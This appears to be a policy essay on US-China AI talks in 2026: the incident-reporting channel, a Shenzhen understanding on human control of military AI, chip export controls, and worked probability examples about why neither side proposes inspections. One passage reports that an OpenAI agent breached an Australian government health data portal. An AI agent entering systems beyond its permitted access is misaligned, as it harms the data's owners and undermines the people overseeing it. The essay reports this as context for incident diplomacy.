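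President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and he and Xi agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). China may have wanted more from the visit than safer AI, as CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* says that Beijing was trying to prevent new American tariffs and export controls. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, judged that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI remained promising.

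Each side was suspicious of the other's reasons for talking. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also expected tighter American controls, which they thought would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient.

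American critics expected China to claim to be behind. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing pleads weakness and gets easier terms, as many in Washington now think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization and when it negotiated with the Obama administration over cybersecurity. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubted that China had chosen to stay out of the race to AGI. He noted that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories had complained about lacking compute, and that some had said they might never catch up.

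So commentators in each country suspected that the other wanted to talk because it was losing, and they can't both have been right.

The talks began in earnest in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade negotiations in New York on the 20th. Xi then visited Washington. On the morning of the 24th, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

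China's position seems to have been different. According to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted them. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that Trump told reporters during the visit that the Chinese wanted to halt American progress because the United States was far ahead, and that he intended to keep that lead.

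The visit still produced two agreements. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported the same agreements but called the technology AI. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording.

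The two governments also disagree about where AI rules should come from. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesman who welcomed talks with Washington but said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Trump rejects global regulation. This dispute didn't prevent the September agreements, which involved only the two countries. The agreements limited neither country's AI, so there was nothing for an inspector to check.

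In Geneva in 2024, American officials warned about loss of control and the Chinese delegation changed the subject. In September 2026, China's president asked for safeguards and the American president resisted them. The United States was ahead in AI both times.

### How the incident channel might work

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the talks, but the governments have settled very little about it. After the September summit, the Greek news site InfoCom noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would count, or what information each side would share.

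Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the broadcaster funded by the American government, what the channel would need. Each country would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the messages. Triolo thought the channel would likely be used if an AI agent broke into computers in the other country. This is plausible, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there.

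Two researchers at the Brookings Institution described similar uses. Kyle Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and said anything affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

The channel could help most when a government can't tell an accident from an attack. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers, and Chinese officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington ordered it. They expect American officials to report a real accident 80 per cent of the time, and to pass off an attack as an accident 40 per cent of the time. A message calling the break-in an accident would lower their estimate to about 18 per cent. But if they think American officials would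 send that message equally often after an attack and after an accident, their estimate stays at 30 per cent.

American officials could make the message more convincing by attaching evidence that is hard to fake, such as the agent's logs, but the logs might also reveal how an American company builds and monitors its agents. Triolo said that the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how it protects sensitive information. Each government would still choose what to send, whereas an inspector might see things that nobody meant to show. A government could therefore be willing to use the channel and still refuse every inspection.

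Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the September results may be close to the most that the relationship can support. He thought cooperation was harder because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thought talking could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later ones. None of them told VOA that they expected inspections.

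### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he hoped the two countries would use the next summit to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". He said they should also "harbour no illusions" about their differences.

The exchange of testing methods was the part closest to verification. If American and Chinese laboratories used the same tests, a later agreement could define limits by the results. But learning how another country tests its models doesn't let anyone test them independently or check whether its reported results are true.

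Six days later, in the week of the summit, the Commerce Department again tightened the chip controls that China had complained about in Geneva. The new rules also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power without buying the hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. With a licence, Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip. Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to develop its own chips.

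Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* cites Xinhua's account that Xi told Trump they should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

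The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had reached a more specific understanding: humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

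The understanding would be hard to monitor. The two halves of Bessent's description set different limits, because a system that automatically shoots down an incoming missile makes a military decision but may not take a major action. A human could also be "involved" merely by approving whatever a machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who supports the understanding, warned that commanders under pressure could come to depend on such recommendations unless the limits were clear. He said China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the United States has similar ambitions and announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

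An inspector could check whether the software required approval, but the army could remove that step before a war. Records of past decisions would be better evidence, but they would also reveal how the army fights.

On the day of Bessent's interview, Trump said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when the governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two leaders expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs were also due for discussion.

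### The American lead and China's suspicion

The wish to stay ahead fits the American side best. In September Trump gave it as his reason for resisting limits, and after Shenzhen he said that "whoever wins SI wins", while Bessent said the United States must stay ahead. A government might say this because it doesn't want China to gain, or because it expects a decisive lead and wouldn't want to slow down even if China gained nothing.

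The US response to a limit that preserved its present lead could help show which of the two motives is at work. Washington would have little reason to refuse if it cared only about the size of China's gains, but it would still refuse if it hoped to turn its lead into lasting dominance. Nobody appears to have proposed such a limit, and China would have its own reasons to reject it.

Bessent also gave a defensive reason, saying that Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best protection was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. On that view, a slowdown would weaken the country's defences as well as its lead. He said the understanding on military decisions had nothing to do with the competition. It was probably easy to reach because each country can keep a human in charge of its missiles without slowing its development of AI.

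The American lead in AI can't explain the American position by itself. Biden sought talks about runaway AI while the United States was ahead. Trump moved from leaving AI alone to joint guardrails in eight weeks, and the lead probably changed little in that time. The two presidents seem to have disagreed about how valuable the lead was and how dangerous the technology was, and Trump may have changed his mind about the danger.

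China's behaviour in Geneva is harder to explain by relative gains. The country that is behind usually benefits more from a limit, so China should have been interested. One explanation, from Scott Kennedy of CSIS, is that Chinese leaders see several races and care most about using AI across the economy, for example in factories and robots. If so, they had little to lose from a limit on the most advanced models, but they also saw little need for one. Remler suspects that China wanted AGI and couldn't keep up. In that case, it should have been keen to slow the United States down, unless it thought a limit would keep it permanently behind while the chip controls stayed in place.

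Dodge, who works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that hostile governments use talks to hold others back, and Trump made the same charge against China in September. The Geneva talks are evidence against the charge in China's case, because the Chinese delegation passed up a chance to discuss limits that would have affected American companies most. Xi's later call for safeguards fits the charge better. But it also fits a sincere change of mind after Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face, and nothing the two governments have agreed so far would slow an American laboratory.

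The American record supports Sullivan's account of Chinese suspicion. The United States tightened its chip controls a year after introducing them and did so again in the week of the Shenzhen summit. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that Washington would keep restricting their compute whatever they agreed to on safety. American officials can answer that the chips have military uses, and that they would be giving up an advantage in return for promises nobody can verify. Because both positions make sense, a trade of chips for verified limits would be difficult even without ill will.

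### Little sign of spite

The two governments have kept making mutually beneficial deals outside AI. In September they agreed in principle to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction, and China said it planned to import American coal. They also extended their trade truce before the tariff cuts were final. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was fairly easy to advance compared with AI and chips, and that early results in farm trade could build trust.

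A spiteful government would be reluctant to sign such deals, but even a fairly hostile one will accept a deal that benefits both sides equally. The United States and China each gain from the trade, so the deals show only that hostility is too weak to outweigh an ordinary profit. Hostility might still change a decision about AI if the gains and losses were more evenly balanced.

The pattern of refusals is better evidence of motive. American officials restrict the chips that matter most for frontier AI and allow sales of weaker ones, as a government would if it feared how its rival might use the best ones. On 20 November Trump said he would accept selling no chips to China, but pointed out that China would then make its own. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it wants its own supply. That is more convincing than the idea that China is refusing to let an American company profit,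 since a country that depends on American chips is vulnerable to the next export control.

### Public refusals and politics at home

The reputation motive predicts refusal in public and flexibility in private. The events of September fit this quite well. The headline of Roytburg (2026), *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes talks that continued even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. The summit ended with a dialogue and a channel, though Trump's statement that morning had given no reason to expect either.

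A wish to look tough fits November less well, because Trump announced the joint guardrails himself at the White House. At the summit in Shenzhen he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*. He later told a Fox News reporter that both he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", so long as they didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value, Frudd reports. These statements needn't conflict, since he could oppose global rules and still accept an agreement with one other government. That distinction explains his words at least as well as a wish to look tough does.

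China's record in 2023 and 2024 is almost the reverse of the prediction. Xi seemed serious about an AI channel at a highly publicized summit, but his diplomats then dismissed the subject in private. China may have wanted credit for cooperating without giving anything up. Or its leaders and diplomats may have had different priorities, as happens in most governments.

Trump's change of tone also came after a bad month at home. His party lost ground in the midterm elections, where voters from both parties opposed unlimited data-centre building, and a series of technical outages led him to replace the White House's cyber director. KJZZ reports the guardrails announcement alongside these setbacks. The setbacks may have made some agreement on AI safety more attractive to him, although he didn't say so.

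Trump's officials also disagree about China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling it American chips, while Bessent has taken a harder line. Such divisions can make it hard to draft an offer, particularly one that combines chips with safety. Domestic politics therefore probably affected the timing of American decisions, but the public evidence doesn't show that it stopped a deal Trump wanted.

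### Secrets and breakout

Fear of exposure and fear of breakout are the reasons that bear most directly on verification, and the talks have tested them least.

Both governments have secrets to protect. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" efforts to distil American models, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. It did not accuse the Chinese government of approving this. The November summit followed spying allegations at Nvidia, which China's foreign ministry called groundless. Americans who believe China is already taking their technology would be wary of Chinese inspectors, and Chinese officials would worry that American inspectors were looking for targets for the next export control. But there is no sign that anyone proposed an inspection visit, so no public account has either government rejecting one for this reason.

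The same goes for breakout. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that many American experts can't believe China is uninterested in AGI and wonder whether it has a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". A government with that fear should ask for better detection. The United States has instead tried to stay ahead and limit China's supply of chips, which protects it somewhat against a secret programme and doesn't require China's consent. Because there is no limit in place, neither government has had to say how quickly it would need to detect a violation.

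A government's failure to propose inspections can be weak evidence of its motive, as an invented example shows. Suppose an analyst thinks a government is equally likely to be motivated mainly by fear of exposure or mainly by a wish to keep its lead. Suppose also that a government that fears exposure would propose no inspections 90 per cent of the time, and one that wants to keep its lead would propose none 80 per cent of the time. If the government proposes none, the analyst should raise the estimated chance that it mainly fears exposure only from 50 to 53 per cent.

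Suppose a government's rival offers a limit with checks that protect secrets. Assume that a government that fears exposure would accept 60 per cent of the time, and one that wants to keep its lead would accept 10 per cent of the time. Acceptance would then raise the probability that the government mainly fears exposure to 86 per cent, and refusal would lower it to 31 per cent. Neither the United States nor China is known to have made the other such an offer in three years of talks.
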